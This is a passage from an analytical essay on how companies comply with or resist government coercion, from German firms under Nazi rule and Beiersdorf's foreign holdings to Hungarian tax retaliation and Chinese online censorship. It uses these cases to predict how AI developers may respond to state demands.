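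### From dismissals to forced labor

The penalties were commercial, yet some of these firms ended up taking part in murder. Hayes explains this by a series of steps, each of which made the next harder to refuse. In early 1933 several leading industrialists, including Carl Bosch of IG Farben, objected to the persecution of Jews, though mostly on practical grounds. Between April and August a group of them drafted a memorandum with the Jewish banker Max Warburg, in which they argued that Jewish and non-Jewish business interests were inseparable, but they never formally delivered it. By mid-1934, 57% of the Jewish managing directors in Germany's 300 leading industrial firms had lost their posts.

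Money made later concessions easier. In 1936 the electrical company AEG needed fresh capital, and a deal with the machine builder Ludwig Loewe would bring in 25 million marks. Officials held up approval because Erich Loewe, who was to join AEG's managing board, was Jewish by Nazi definitions. AEG's leaders had spoken against purging Jews in 1933, but they now moved him to the less powerful supervisory board and removed three other Jewish members.

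By the end of 1937, big firms had made only about twenty of the roughly 300 substantial purchases of Jewish-owned businesses. Then the regime moved from encouraging sales to enforcing them, and cut off raw materials and government contracts to any firm with a Jewish director. Big companies now rushed to buy, mainly so that rivals would not get more. By the end of October 1938, Deutsche Bank had helped arrange or finance about 330 such takeovers. The state then taxed or confiscated 60 to 80% of what buyers paid in the larger sales. Hayes thinks the banks kept far less than their gross income suggests.

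By 1939 a company had difficulty objecting to a new request without condemning what it had already done. That year Degussa agreed to smelt gold and silver that the state had extorted from German Jews. In 1940 the metal came from the Jews of Łódź, and later from the SS, who took it from camps and shooting sites. Hayes asks on what grounds the company could have refused by then. Degussa could still have refused, but its managers would have had to explain how this metal differed from what they had already agreed to smelt.

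Firms' use of forced labor followed the same course. Starting in 1934, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, offered to lease camp prisoners to companies, and every major company at first refused. In early 1941, to build its Auschwitz plant, IG Farben traded building materials to the SS for prisoners and gravel. The SS used the materials to add a floor to most of the camp's barracks so that it could hold more people. By 1943 almost every large firm was using prisoners. The army had called up eleven million workers, and firms expected their competitors to take any prisoners they declined.

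The SS charged employers a daily fee for each prisoner. Hungry, untrained prisoners produced little, so employers tried to recover the fee by working them longer and feeding them less. Between 13,000 and 28,000 prisoners died at IG Farben's Auschwitz factory and mines before the evacuation of January 1945. In all, the SS and its customers put 1.1 million camp prisoners to work, about half of them on government projects. Between 500,000 and 600,000 of the 1.1 million died.

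By then managers had reason to fear the regime. In 1942 it pushed Reusch and Poensgen out of their companies, and in 1943 it guillotined two Deutsche Bank branch directors after informers reported their disparaging remarks about Nazism. But those executions punished speech, so they are weak evidence of what would have happened to a company that declined prisoner labor.

Greed explains little of this either. Degesch, a subsidiary of Degussa and IG Farben, earned only about 40,000 marks between 1941 and 1944 by selling the pesticide Zyklon B to Auschwitz and Majdanek, where the SS used it to murder people. Its business manager knew this and continued the deliveries. Hayes attributes such conduct mostly to habit and ambition, and to managers who had stopped asking what their ordinary decisions were for. In his view, executives who behaved rationally under Nazi rule "in effect acted ideologically",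 whatever they privately believed.

### What this predicts for AI developers

If Hayes is right, AI developers will worry about nationalization, but they will more often cooperate because they fear a more willing competitor. A developer that dislikes a military or surveillance contract will ask who gets the work if it declines, and what that company will learn from it. The profit view also predicts that firms will compete for contracts, but on Hayes's account a developer may even accept work it expects to earn nothing from, to keep a rival out.

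AI developers would probably give way first on timing and safeguards. IG Farben wanted to make rubber anyway, but it gave up control over how quickly and where. Similarly, a developer may be glad to sell to a government but prefer to test its model for another six months, and it could give up that testing if a competitor is ready now.

On this view, a firm's refusal should last while its main rivals also refuse, and weaken soon after one of them accepts, as happened at Hutschenreuther. A government could therefore weaken other firms' refusals by winning over a single capable supplier, without threatening anyone else. It could also do what Eckell did and quietly withhold what a developer needs to grow, such as power connections or export licenses, while approving a competitor's requests.

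Chief executives may not fully control how far their firms cooperate. A division that depends on government contracts will make friends in the ministries it serves, and it may resist limits that headquarters tries to impose. On this view, the earliest concessions matter most, because a company that has handed over one kind of data will struggle to explain why it won't hand over the next.

Two kinds of evidence would count against this view: a developer that kept refusing for years after a capable rival had taken over the work, or developers that gave in to threats of seizure when no competitor could have replaced them. The German comparison may also overstate the danger, since the Nazi state could give a new fiber company money, materials and customers, and fiber was not very hard to make. How far the prediction holds for AI depends on whether a government can find or build a substitute for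 a leading model as quickly as the Nazi state could for fiber.

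## The view that firms can protect their room to refuse

A third group of scholars, mostly economists and political scientists, thinks firms can influence whether they are able to refuse a government. IG Farben could turn down the rayon request in 1939 partly because the regime had no other firm to do IG Farben's work, while the steelmakers objected to losing their ore fields and lost them anyway. These scholars think a firm can keep the ability to refuse if it prepares early, holds something the state cannot easily get elsewhere, or has allies with power of their own. They accept that profit and fear both matter, and add that how much refusing hurts a firm depends partly on decisions it made years before the state asked it for anything.

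### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon gave the best-known account of how firms lose this ability, in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. He called it the obsolescing bargain, and he had in mind mainly foreign mining and oil companies. It works roughly like this:

1. Before the company invests, the government wants its money and skills, and the company can still go elsewhere. It gets low taxes and a long concession.
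2. The company spends the money on a mine, which it cannot move and could not sell for anything near what it cost.
3. The mine succeeds. The risk that justified the generous terms has gone, and they now look like a giveaway.
4. Local engineers learn to run the mine, so the government needs the company less each year.
5. The government reopens the deal. It raises taxes, demands a share of the ownership or takes the mine, and the company usually accepts worse terms to avoid losing everything.

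*Political Risk as a Hold-Up Problem* (Shotts, 2015) reduces this to two moves. A firm decides whether to invest, and then the government decides whether to expropriate. An example with invented numbers shows why the order matters. Suppose a plant costs $100 million and would bring its owner $150 million. Once the plant is built, the government could seize it and earn $90 million, which is less than the owner would earn because the government would run it less well. Seizing it would also scare off other investors, costing the government $60 million. The government would still gain $30 million by seizing the plant, whatever it had promised beforehand. A firm that expects this won't build the plant, and both sides lose.

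The firm can change these numbers. If it keeps essential parts or know-how abroad, the plant might be worth only $40 million to the government, which would then leave it alone. Having allies who would retaliate increases what the government would lose by seizing the plant. The firm can also build in stages, so that a seizure would always put later stages at risk. The same reasoning applies to demands short of seizure, such as an order to hand over customer records.

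Vernon's account best fits firms with heavy equipment, such as the foreign owners of factories in Russia after 2022. It fits less well where the host government keeps needing something new from the firm, because a firm that keeps inventing can withhold what it develops next. It also explains little about a firm's dealings with its home government.

### Beiersdorf's ring

Firms usually prepare by hedging. *Managing Political Risk in Global Business* (Jones and Lubinski, 2011) covers the history of Beiersdorf, the Hamburg company that makes Nivea skin cream, from 1914 to 1990. The case is unusually informative because it covers a long enough period to show the costs of hedging.

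Just before the First World War, exports made up 42% of Beiersdorf's sales, and its toothpaste, Pebeco, led the American market. In 1919 the US government seized the Pebeco trademark and sold it to Beiersdorf's former American partner. Because a trademark is a separate legal right in each country, a government can take it as easily as a factory, even though it looks like the most movable of assets. The new owner can also use it immediately to compete against the old one.

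After the First World War, Beiersdorf's chief executive, Willy Jacobsohn, set up companies in Switzerland and the Netherlands to hold trademarks and recover lost ones, betting that both countries would stay neutral in another war. He needed them for another purpose when the Nazis took power. Beiersdorf's main owners and three of its senior managers were Jewish, and within two months competitors were trying to start a boycott. The Jewish managers resigned, and Jacobsohn moved to Amsterdam to run the foreign business.

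He first wanted to put the thirteen foreign affiliates under a British holding company, but the German authorities refused. In October 1934 he built what the managers called the ring. The Dutch company at its center bought the main raw materials, checked quality, and coordinated research and advertising, and the other affiliates paid it an annual fee. Hamburg received a license fee based on sales and supplied the few materials the affiliates could not make, so German officials had less to tax or control.

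The company went along with the regime in Germany but ran a completely different campaign abroad. Its Nivea advertisements in Germany used blond, athletic models and the gothic type the Nazis favored, and the Nazi press praised them.

Beiersdorf came closest to outright defiance in October 1938, when the regime told companies to disclose foreign assets they had disguised and offered some of them exemption from punishment. Beiersdorf ignored the request and kept hiding its ownership. By then Jacobsohn had fled to the United States, and a Swiss business partner, Richard Doetsch, had taken over the ring. In February 1940, with German approval, Beiersdorf sold Doetsch the Swiss company, Pilot, for 30,000 francs. A private agreement let Beiersdorf buy it back at any time for the same price.

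The ring did several things well. It gave Jacobsohn a job outside Germany until he could emigrate. The chemist Eugen Unna also survived, returned to Hamburg in 1945 and rejoined the management. The affiliates lent to one another beyond the reach of German currency controls. In 1938 they earned 900,000 Reichsmarks and paid a third of it to the parent.

It did much less to protect the assets after 1945. Communist governments took the affiliates in central and eastern Europe, and the Allies seized those in the United States, Britain, Austria and the Netherlands. Doetsch still held the Swiss, French and Italian companies, but he had sworn to the Allies that Pilot belonged to him and refused to give it back. He argued, not unreasonably, that returning it would put him at risk. Beiersdorf spent the next four decades buying back its own brands. Jones and Lubinski's estimates for the main markets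 are:

| Country | Who held the business or brand | Recovered | Cost (millions of 2009 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Doetsch, the trustee | 1958 | 1.0 |
| Italy | Doetsch's Italian partner | 1963 | none |
| Denmark | An employee of a former partner firm | 1966 | 3.3 |
| France | A former Beiersdorf manager | 1968–74 | 39.4 |
| United States | Carl Herzog, the trustee | 1973 | 19.3 |
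| Britain | Smith & Nephew, a health care company | 1992 | 126.0 |

Four smaller markets bring the total to about $213 million, well over half of it in Britain. Beiersdorf recovered its property cheaply in small markets where one friendly person held it. The Italian partner asked only for a five-year contract for his son. Herzog was also a friend, but he bought the American trademarks for himself and kept them until he retired at 88.

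The ring worked against the government it was designed to resist, but not against governments that had fought Germany and recognized that the assets were German. It also left Beiersdorf dependent on a handful of trustees, because a secret agreement is very hard to enforce.

Some historians see cloaking, or hiding a company's true ownership, as a way of helping the Nazi war economy. Jones and Lubinski reject that reading for Beiersdorf because its cloaking began years before the regime gave the practice brief and inconsistent support. Their case seems strong for a company the regime had reason to despise, but it may not apply to firms like IG Farben, which also used foreign holding companies.

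Beiersdorf is weaker evidence that firms can protect their ability to refuse. In Germany the company conformed, probably more than anyone required. Its hedge made it easier to live with the regime but gave it little power to refuse the regime's demands.

### Allies

A firm acting alone can do little to deter a government from punishing it, so the view also depends on what other firms do. Sinanoglu and colleagues argue more generally that private companies outside the government's control can pay for opposition parties, independent newspapers and protests, and that a government that controls credit and contracts can cut off this funding without arresting anyone. Mexican businesses supported the opposition National Action Party for two decades before it won the presidency in 2000. In Ukraine in 2004, businesses paid for thousands of video cameras to record election fraud, and for the protesters'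 tents, heaters and food.

On this view, a private sector's strength depends on its size, wealth and variety, and on how well the law protects property from arbitrary seizure. In Georgia and Turkey, where business is fairly strong, companies have campaigned against "foreign agent" bills that would cut off foreign funding for civil society groups. When Mozambique's government restricted the internet in late 2024, the head of the main business group said "there's nothing we can do about it".

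They also point out that, leaving oil states aside, nearly all rich countries with large and diverse private sectors are democracies. That correlation does not show which came first, and some of the wealth is probably a result of democracy. Brookings' *Democracy is good for the economy. Can business defend it?* (2024) cites a study of 175 countries in which becoming a democracy raised income per person by 20 to 25% over the next 25 years. The Mexican and Ukrainian cases are better evidence because they show what the money bought.

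Sinanoglu and colleagues qualify their argument by warning that even a rich private sector remains open to regulatory coercion, because every government decides whom to audit, license and hire. After Aydın Doğan's Turkish media outlets covered a charity-embezzlement scandal involving the ruling party, the tax office imposed a fine of 3.8 billion lira, the largest on a company in the country's history. By 2018 government allies owned his media empire. Sinanoglu and colleagues think American firms are especially exposed to antitrust cases, since large majorities of both parties' voters want stricter enforcement and a politically motivated case would look like a popular policy.

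Other firms are often poor allies. When Vladimir Putin jailed Khodorkovsky, other Russian business leaders did almost nothing, although any of them could have been next. Brookings finds that American businesses are good at blocking laws and winning loopholes but bad at organizing for shared goals, partly because different industries want different policies.

### Retaliation in Hungary

If firms could keep their independence under any entrenched government, they should have been able to do so in Hungary under Viktor Orbán. The country was an EU member with private property and contested elections, and opposition politicians did not face arrest.

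For her working paper, *Economic Retaliation and the Decline of Opposition Quality*, the political scientist Hanna Folsz tracked nearly every business whose owner or director ran for office. She used tax enforcement as a stand-in for retaliation in general because audits leave a record, unlike informal pressure on a firm's suppliers.

Tax enforcement rose significantly at firms linked to opposition candidates, and rose more where the candidate owned the firm, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Economic Retaliation and the Decline of Opposition Quality in Hungary* (2025). Compared with firms linked to Orbán's party, Fidesz, these firms were also less likely to stay in business, and they lost jobs and profits. The Stanford account gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to say how much a typical owner stood to lose.

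The gap in survival and profit could partly reflect favors to Fidesz firms, not just punishment of opposition firms. The tax result is less open to this objection. It may understate the danger, because owners who expected the worst treatment probably never ran for office.

Folsz's survey experiment with opposition elites also found that people who depend on the state for their living were about 13% less likely to stand for the opposition. One of her interviews suggests why a well-prepared business may not be enough. In 2019 the Socialists in Miskolc persuaded a respected businessman to run. He withdrew after his wife reminded him that their daughter worked in the local passport office and would lose her job.

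Being close to the government was also risky. The media and construction magnate Lajos Simicska had helped bring Orbán to power and won lucrative contracts in return. After they fell out over an advertising tax, he lost the contracts and his media companies. The opposition did not want him, because his own dealings with the government had been corrupt.

Orbán lost power in April 2026. In Gultasli's interview *Dr. Folsz* (2026), Folsz said that retaliation had increased in the years after the opposition party Tisza emerged, and that civil liberties lawyers had told her they were seeing more retaliatory firings. Yet people became more willing to take part, in her view partly because Tisza led the polls for about a year and a half. The fear of retaliation depends on people expecting that the government will still be in power to carry it out, or at least that nobody will reverse it.

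It is not yet clear whether the firms Folsz studied have recovered, and the end of political audits does not reopen any that closed. The pressure is now on firms that were close to Orbán. The new government, led by Péter Magyar, is canceling contracts and reclaiming money from the old government's favorites, according to Pester Lloyd's *Kassensturz in Budapest* (2026), though the results depend on the courts. Novinky's *Obří audit v Maďarsku* (2026) reports that in September the government told the tax authority to review politicians' wealth over the past twenty years.

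The conservative newspaper Magyar Nemzet calls the campaign revenge, according to Republika English's *Hungary* (2026). Recovering stolen public money is a legitimate aim, and a newspaper sympathetic to the old government has reason to describe it otherwise. But Tisza's two-thirds majority lets it amend the constitution, and Folsz herself notes how little restrains it. The Hungarian case suggests that neutrality might have protected companies better than loyalty, at least over sixteen years.

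### Jakob Reichert and Karl Lange

Nazi Germany is a test of whether an organized industry can protect its room to refuse better than a single company can. *Lobbying Hitler* (Bera, 2016) compares two managers of important trade associations. Jakob Reichert, of the iron and steel industry, unexpectedly resisted state control, and Karl Lange, of the machine builders, accommodated it. In the war economy, Reichert had become powerless and eventually killed himself, while Lange had become indispensable.

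By the mid-1930s, the association behind Reichert could no longer give him much support. *Fascism and Capitalism* (Bauerkämper, 2022) describes how a law of February 1934 regrouped German industry under state supervision, and appointed officials replaced its elected representatives. The regime also needed the established steelmakers less once the Hermann-Göring-Werke existed.

The comparison counts somewhat against the idea that firms can refuse if they hold something the state needs, though two careers cannot prove much and a suicide can have causes unrelated to policy. Lange became hard to replace by being useful, and he might well have lost that position if he had used it to refuse something important.

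Holding back quietly for commercial reasons worked better. The Ruhr coal owners were wary of debt and spare capacity, and mostly declined to make synthetic fuel despite the regime's inducements. They built only two plants, which supplied 12% of Germany's fuel. They never said they opposed the regime's aims, and most of them probably did not.

Timing seems to matter more, and preparation less, than the view's supporters suggest. German industry was best placed to refuse in early 1933, when it still had elected representatives and the regime still needed its money, but it paid for Hitler's election campaign instead. By the time Reichert resisted, the institutions that could have supported him were gone.

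### What this predicts for AI developers

If this view is right, an AI developer can refuse most easily early, while courts can still overturn a punishment and before the company depends on the government's goodwill. Some American law firms sued over the orders against them in 2025, while that was still possible.

Abroad, the obsolescing bargain should apply most directly to data centers. Before building one, a developer can set terms for who may see customer data, or build in a neighboring country instead. Once it has spent billions, it cannot move the buildings or the power supply, so the host can reopen the terms. The developer does have one advantage over Vernon's mining companies, because a seized AI model is surpassed within months, while a seized mine produces for decades. The developer can therefore still gain leverage by withholding its newer models, as long as no rival offers an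 equivalent.

In a developer's home country, the equivalent moment is the first contract. Before a ministry has built a model into its daily work, it can accept the developer's restrictions on use or buy from someone else. Once the ministry depends on the model, the developer has more bargaining power, but officials also have a reason to compel it to comply instead of changing suppliers.

Developers will probably also hedge by running foreign business through separate companies with local partners. Beiersdorf's experience suggests that this can protect staff and revenue from one government but give the partners a good deal of power. The outcome could be worse for an AI developer, because Beiersdorf could buy Nivea back, but a company cannot recover a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once a partner has copied them.

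Brookings lists the businesses most exposed when democracy erodes, including those that need government licenses or contracts, make long-term investments, rely on highly educated staff or work in communications. AI developers fit all four descriptions, so they have more reason than most companies to defend independent courts before they need them, though the record of business solidarity suggests that few will.

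The Hungarian evidence also suggests that developers will refuse more readily when they expect a government to lose power soon, and less readily just after it has won an election. The effect of preparation is harder to test, because a well-prepared company may also differ from its rivals in size or in its founders' convictions. The most useful test would be a case where a government makes the same demand of several developers at once. Those that had already written limits into their contracts, and earned little from the government, should hold out longer than the rest.

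## Whether firms comply before they are ordered to

Companies sometimes censor a product, drop a supplier or sign a loyalty pledge before any official asks them to. People who hold the profit view think firms do this because anticipating a government's wishes may get them better treatment than their competitors. On the fear view, firms do it to protect themselves from possible punishment. Those who think firms can preserve their ability to refuse mostly see an avoidable mistake, since the firm gives up something the government might never have demanded, and officials learn that they can ask for more.

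In 2025, some American law firms made deals with the Trump administration before it had issued an order against them. The fullest evidence of early compliance, though, comes from internet companies in China, because hundreds of them work under the same law and outsiders can detect the words they block, whereas they can't detect a manager's decision to stay silent.

These companies rarely act without some kind of order, because the law makes them responsible for whatever appears on their services and leaves them to work out which words and pages to remove. Preemptive compliance is whatever they remove beyond what a specific instruction or a reasonable reading of that duty requires. When the law is vague, no one can say exactly where preemptive compliance begins.

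### How vague rules make firms guess

Chinese rules on online content are broad. According to *Missing Links* (2023), by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, they prohibit content "undermining social stability", and since 2020 regulators have also told companies to resist "indecency, vulgarity, and kitsch". Officials can fine a company or revoke its license for controlling content badly, and they publish figures on which platforms attract the most complaints. In 2021 the microblogging site Weibo drew 53 million of the 166 million reports of prohibited material.

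The penalties are unpredictable as well. Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues, in *Every Rose Has Its Thorn*, describe a 2014 campaign against online pornography in which regulators fined the internet company Sina 5.1 million yuan and temporarily revoked some of its licenses, and Sina's share price fell.

Under vague rules, even a tiny risk of a fine can make a company delete many posts. Suppose, for illustration, that hosting a post earns a company one cent, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that officials will object and fine it $100,000. The expected fine is ten cents, so the company deletes the post, even though officials would almost certainly have left it alone. Under a precise rule, the company would know the post was legal and keep it.

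Vague rules help the government in other ways. Users can get around an exact list of banned words with puns and misspellings, but a company with a general duty to censor has to keep finding and removing new ones. The company also pays the staff who do this and takes much of the blame for the censorship.

Vague rules lead to more censorship when the penalty a company faces for removing too little is much larger than what it loses by removing too much. This is usually true in China, because users who dislike a heavily censored service have few alternatives that censor less. But where regulators seldom check, a company can interpret vague rules leniently, and precise rules can also be extremely harsh. China's "core socialist values" rule for generative AI is also vague, so a developer that runs a Chinese version of its chatbot has to guess what the rule prohibits.

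The China scholar Perry Link compared the Chinese government to an anaconda in a chandelier. The snake changes how the people below behave without having to strike. Citizen Lab's *Keyword Censorship in Chinese Mobile Games* (2017) applies this comparison to companies that make entertainment with very little political content.

A firm has much less to guess about when a government threatens its local staff, and the staff at risk seldom make the decisions. When Google stopped censoring its Chinese search engine in 2010, it stressed that its US executives had made the decision and that officials should not blame its Chinese employees, according to Digital Media Wire.

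Some firms also want officials to notice that they are cooperative. Yahoo, for example, signed the Chinese internet industry's voluntary Public Pledge on Self-discipline.

### How much Chinese platforms decide for themselves

If officials gave companies a list of banned words, competing apps would block nearly the same ones. Knockel and colleagues checked this by extracting the blocklists from four Chinese live-video apps. They found 17,547 different words and phrases, with little overlap between companies. An earlier comparison of two chat programs found that only 3% of 4,256 blocked terms were on both lists.

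In a larger study, *Measuring Decentralization of Chinese Keyword Censorship via Mobile Games*, Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata (2017) collected more than 180,000 blocked terms from over 200 games to find out where the lists come from. If provincial officials dictated the lists, games made in the same place should have similar ones. The researchers also checked whether lists varied with the type of game or the date regulators approved it. Only a shared publisher or developer consistently predicted similar lists.

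This is good evidence against a central list, but weaker evidence that companies choose carefully, because developers may reuse a list they already have. Game companies also have to submit their lists to regulators, who can presumably object to one that looks too short.

Companies also use censorship tools for their own purposes. Citizen Lab's *Harmonized Histories?* (2016) followed three of the live-video apps for a year and found competitors' names among the blocked words. The online retailer Jingdong blocks a pun on its own name that means "Dog East". A government would have no obvious reason to want either kind of block.

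Microsoft's Bing, the only major foreign search engine still available in China, allows a comparison between Chinese and foreign firms. *Missing Links* tested eight platforms and found more than 60,000 censorship rules. To distinguish censored searches from those that simply had no results, the researchers used queries that should always return something, such as a request for pages containing either "microsoft" or the suspect phrase. If nothing came back, the phrase had triggered a rule.

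They then estimated how many web pages each rule could hide. Of the three search engines, the Chinese company Sogou censored the most overall, and Bing censored slightly less than Baidu, the market leader. But Bing censored political and religious topics more than Baidu did, and pornography and crime less.

Baidu and Bing differ most clearly in how they treat China's leader. Baidu had 559 rules containing the character for Xi, many of them aimed at particular puns or insults. Bing had one rule, which restricted every search containing that character to approved websites, mostly state-sanctioned news. The same character appears in the ordinary Chinese words for "study" and "habit", so, taken literally, the rule would also restrict a student's search for a study guide.

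The estimate measures how many pages a rule could hide, not how often people search for them, so it may misstate what users lose. Microsoft said it was looking into the findings, according to Fox News. Quartz's *Here’s why Bing China censors this cute tank-dog* reported that an earlier test of more than 30,000 search terms also found Bing blocking more than Baidu.

Bing's single broad rule is probably cheaper to run than hundreds of narrow ones. A foreign company may also expect less forgiveness for a mistake, and so censor more than it has to. Either way, these results count against an argument Western companies have often made for entering China, that they would censor less than their local competitors.

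### Yahoo, Google and LinkedIn in China

That argument was more plausible in 2006. Human Rights Watch's *Race to the Bottom* (2006) compared foreign internet companies in China and found that Yahoo censored its search engine about as heavily as Baidu did, while Google and Microsoft gave users noticeably more information on sensitive subjects.

Yahoo's best-known case is that of Shi Tao, a journalist in Changsha. In April 2004 he used a Yahoo email account to send an overseas website his notes on a Propaganda Department instruction about the coming anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. State security officers asked Yahoo for information about the account, and Yahoo supplied it. In 2005 a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison for leaking state secrets. According to Human Rights Watch, Yahoo handed over information on four government critics, including Shi. The company settled with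 his family in 2007, and he left prison in 2013.

Yahoo told Congress that its Chinese employees could have faced criminal charges if it had refused to disclose user records. That may well be true, and if so, the disclosure was not preemptive compliance. But Yahoo had earlier chosen freely to offer email in China in a way that put users' records within reach of the police.

When Google opened a censored search engine, Google.cn, in January 2006, it kept its email and blogging services out of China so that the police could not demand users' data. It also told users when it had removed results. Keeping those services out is one of the better examples of a firm protecting its ability to refuse, because it prevented one kind of demand before anyone had made it.

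The Chinese government required Google to censor its search results, but Google had to guess which sites to censor and wrote its own blacklist. The journalist Clive Thompson reported in 2006 that Google's engineers set up a computer inside China and had it try to open foreign websites one after another. They added any site the national firewall blocked to the blacklist.

Google justified this at the time by saying that better access to information outweighed its discomfort about censoring some results. It changed its mind in January 2010. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) explains that hackers in China had attacked the company's systems, and that it had found outsiders routinely reading the Gmail accounts of dozens of human rights activists. In March, after Chinese officials told it that self-censorship was "a non-negotiable legal requirement" (Google's words), it began sending Google.cn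 users to its uncensored Hong Kong site. An official accused it of breaking a written promise.

The withdrawal was partial. Google kept its sales and research staff in China, and that summer it replaced the automatic redirect with a link. The government then renewed its license. Google later worked on another censored search engine, Project Dragonfly. The profit view can explain some of this, because Google trailed Baidu in China and had less to lose than a market leader. It explains less well why Google publicly gave up a growing market when a quiet compromise was available.

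LinkedIn, the professional networking site that Microsoft later bought, opened a Chinese version in 2014 and accepted censorship as a condition. At first it went further and hid sensitive posts by members in China from readers worldwide, saying this protected those members. Within months, its chief executive said the company was reconsidering the practice.

Seven years of cooperation did not protect LinkedIn from pressure by Chinese regulators. In March 2021 it stopped accepting new members in China, and The New York Times reported that the country's internet regulator had reprimanded it for failing to control political content. That autumn LinkedIn blocked the profiles of several American journalists inside China, which drew criticism from members of Congress. In October it announced that it would close the Chinese site, citing tougher compliance requirements, and replace it with a jobs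 app that had no social feed. It closed the app in 2023. LinkedIn's experience supports the view that advance compliance is often a mistake, although a site that refused to censor at all would probably have lasted only months.

### Apple's apps, engravings and data centers

Apple has much more at stake in China than any of these companies. China provides nearly a fifth of its revenue, and Apple assembles almost all its products there. According to Fortune (2021), regulators made Apple shut its iTunes Store in China in 2016 and stopped it from storing an encryption key for Apple Pay, and its Chinese sales began to slide. Around that time, Apple reportedly agreed to invest more than $275 billion in China over five years and to "strictly abide by Chinese laws and regulations". Its Chinese sales later recovered.

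Apple's control of its App Store makes it unusually useful to censors, because iPhone users generally can't install software from anywhere else. In December 2016 it removed the New York Times app, saying that the authorities had told it to. The Los Angeles Times (2017) noted that other international news apps stayed up, and that Apple removed the app on the same day a Times reporter had asked it about a potentially embarrassing story. Both facts are suspicious, but the authorities had their own reasons to dislike the Times, whose website they were already blocking.

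In July 2017 Apple removed many of the most popular VPN apps, which people use to get around China's national firewall. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Apple said it had no choice because Chinese law required VPN operators to have a license.

Other removals are harder to attribute to legal requirements. Citizen Lab's *Engrave Danger* (2021) compares the nearly 1,000 apps that Apple says it removed in mainland China at the government's request with reports of tens of thousands of removals, some by a system that looks for apps likely to upset officials. The gap overstates how many removals were political, because Apple removed more than 30,000 apps in 2020 alone for lacking a license, and most of those were games. Tech Transparency Project's *Apple Is Censoring its App Store for China* offers stronger evidence. Almost a third of the 3,200 apps it found missing from the Chinese store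 dealt with sensitive subjects, though some developers may never have offered their apps there.

Apple's filter on the short messages customers can have engraved on an iPad or AirTag is the clearest case of censorship that nobody ordered, though a trivial one. *Engrave Danger* tested the filter in six regions, using more than 500,000 terms that Chinese apps and blocklists were known to censor. It found 1,105 rules, of which 1,045 applied in mainland China. Some of the political rules also applied in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Customers in Taiwan could not engrave the words for "supreme leader", although nothing in Taiwanese law required Apple to reject them.

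Apple said it curated the rules largely by hand, without any government involvement. The researchers think Apple copied them, because the blocked terms included ten obscure names, all with the surname Zhang, that also appeared on a list a Chinese company used.

By February 2022 Apple had dropped its political rules in Taiwan but kept them in Hong Kong, including bans on "freedom of the press" and "freedom of religion". Citizen Lab's *Engrave Condition* (2022) considers four explanations for this:

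- Hong Kong's National Security Law lets police order deletions, but it does not tell companies to filter in advance, and no other large American technology firm was known to do so there.
- Apple might have wanted to protect customers from arrest, but it had never said so and did nothing similar elsewhere.
- It might not have understood its own list. That explains how the rules got there, but not why Apple kept them in Hong Kong after the first study told it about them.
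- It might have wanted to please Beijing. The researchers call this plausible, but had no internal documents to confirm it.

Carelessness deserves more attention than it gets in any of the three main views. Copying another company's list takes almost no effort, and an employee may have done it without thinking about politics. But the firm chose to keep the Hong Kong rules after the publicity.

Apple's handling of customer data in China started with a legal requirement, the 2017 Cybersecurity Law, which requires foreign companies to store user data in mainland China. In 2018 Apple moved its mainland customers' iCloud data, including photos, contacts and backups, to a government-owned company in Guizhou province. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Apple had also agreed to keep the encryption keys in China, which it had previously resisted. The Times found no proof that the government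 had used the keys. But with a state-owned company holding the data, Apple would find it much harder to refuse a government demand for it than if the data had never been moved.

### The Navalny app

In September 2021 Apple and Google gave in to the Russian government after an open threat and removed the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny's app. The app told voters which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party in each district. Russia's censor had ordered the companies on August 19 to disable it, but they left it up for four weeks.

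On September 16, the day before voting began in the parliamentary elections, the censor threatened large fines, and Google and Apple sent representatives to a hearing in the upper house of parliament. The representatives could not say what their companies would do, according to a censorship official quoted in Interfax's *Smart Voting app removed from Google Play and App Store* (2021). Meduza (2021), citing sources who had spoken to The New York Times, reports that Russian officials also named specific Google employees in Russia whom they would prosecute. The Smart Voting app disappeared from both stores on September 17. NetBlocks (2021), which monitors internet access, found that it was still available in other countries.

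Neither company seems to have volunteered much. At about the same time, Apple switched off Private Relay, a feature that hides a user's internet address, in Russia, according to The Moscow Times' *Apple, Google Delete Navalny App on Day of Russian Parliamentary Vote* (2021). The August order concerned the app, so switching off Private Relay may have been an extra concession or a response to an undisclosed request.

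The Kremlin welcomed the removal as "compliance with legal requirements", and Navalny called the companies Putin's accomplices. The ruling party kept its two-thirds majority, though nobody can say how much the app would have changed the result. The companies could probably have prepared better. Officials had made their demands clear for a month, yet the employees they threatened were still in Russia on the eve of the vote.

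### Hollywood and Nazi Germany

Historians argued over a similar question about the American film industry in 2013. In *The Collaboration*, Ben Urwand accused the Hollywood studios of working with the Nazi regime to keep their German market. From 1932 Germany could refuse import permits to a company that made an anti-German film anywhere in the world. Georg Gyssling, the German consul in Los Angeles, used this to press studios for changes, and Urwand holds that they cut scenes and dropped whole projects to satisfy him. Thomas Doherty, whose *Hollywood and Hitler, 1933–1939* appeared the same year, called the charge slanderous. He attributed the studios' conduct to ordinary commercial timidity, shaped by the industry's own censors, isolationist feeling at home and a general reluctance to offend any foreign market. He also pointed out that Warner Bros. left Germany early and released *Confessions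 of a Nazi Spy* in 1939. The two agree on much of what the studios did, and Doherty is more persuasive about the word "collaboration", which suggests a shared purpose that Urwand doesn't quite establish. But Gyssling had no legal power in California, so whatever their motives, studios that changed films for American audiences to suit him were complying with a foreign government where it had no authority over them.

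### Separating fear from profit

Fear and profit are hard to tell apart as motives in many of these cases, because Apple and LinkedIn feared losing Chinese profits. It helps to ask what a firm expected to happen if it did nothing. A frightened firm expects to lose something it already has, such as its license or its employees' freedom, while a firm after profit expects no change but complies in the hope of gaining something.

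By that test, fear explains the Navalny case best. Hosting one free app made no difference to either company's income, both ignored an order for weeks, and both gave in when officials threatened their staff. Profit explains why live-video apps block the names of their competitors. Neither motive explains Apple's engraving rules in Taiwan very well, since the company faced no evident reward or punishment there and dropped the rules within months of the publicity.

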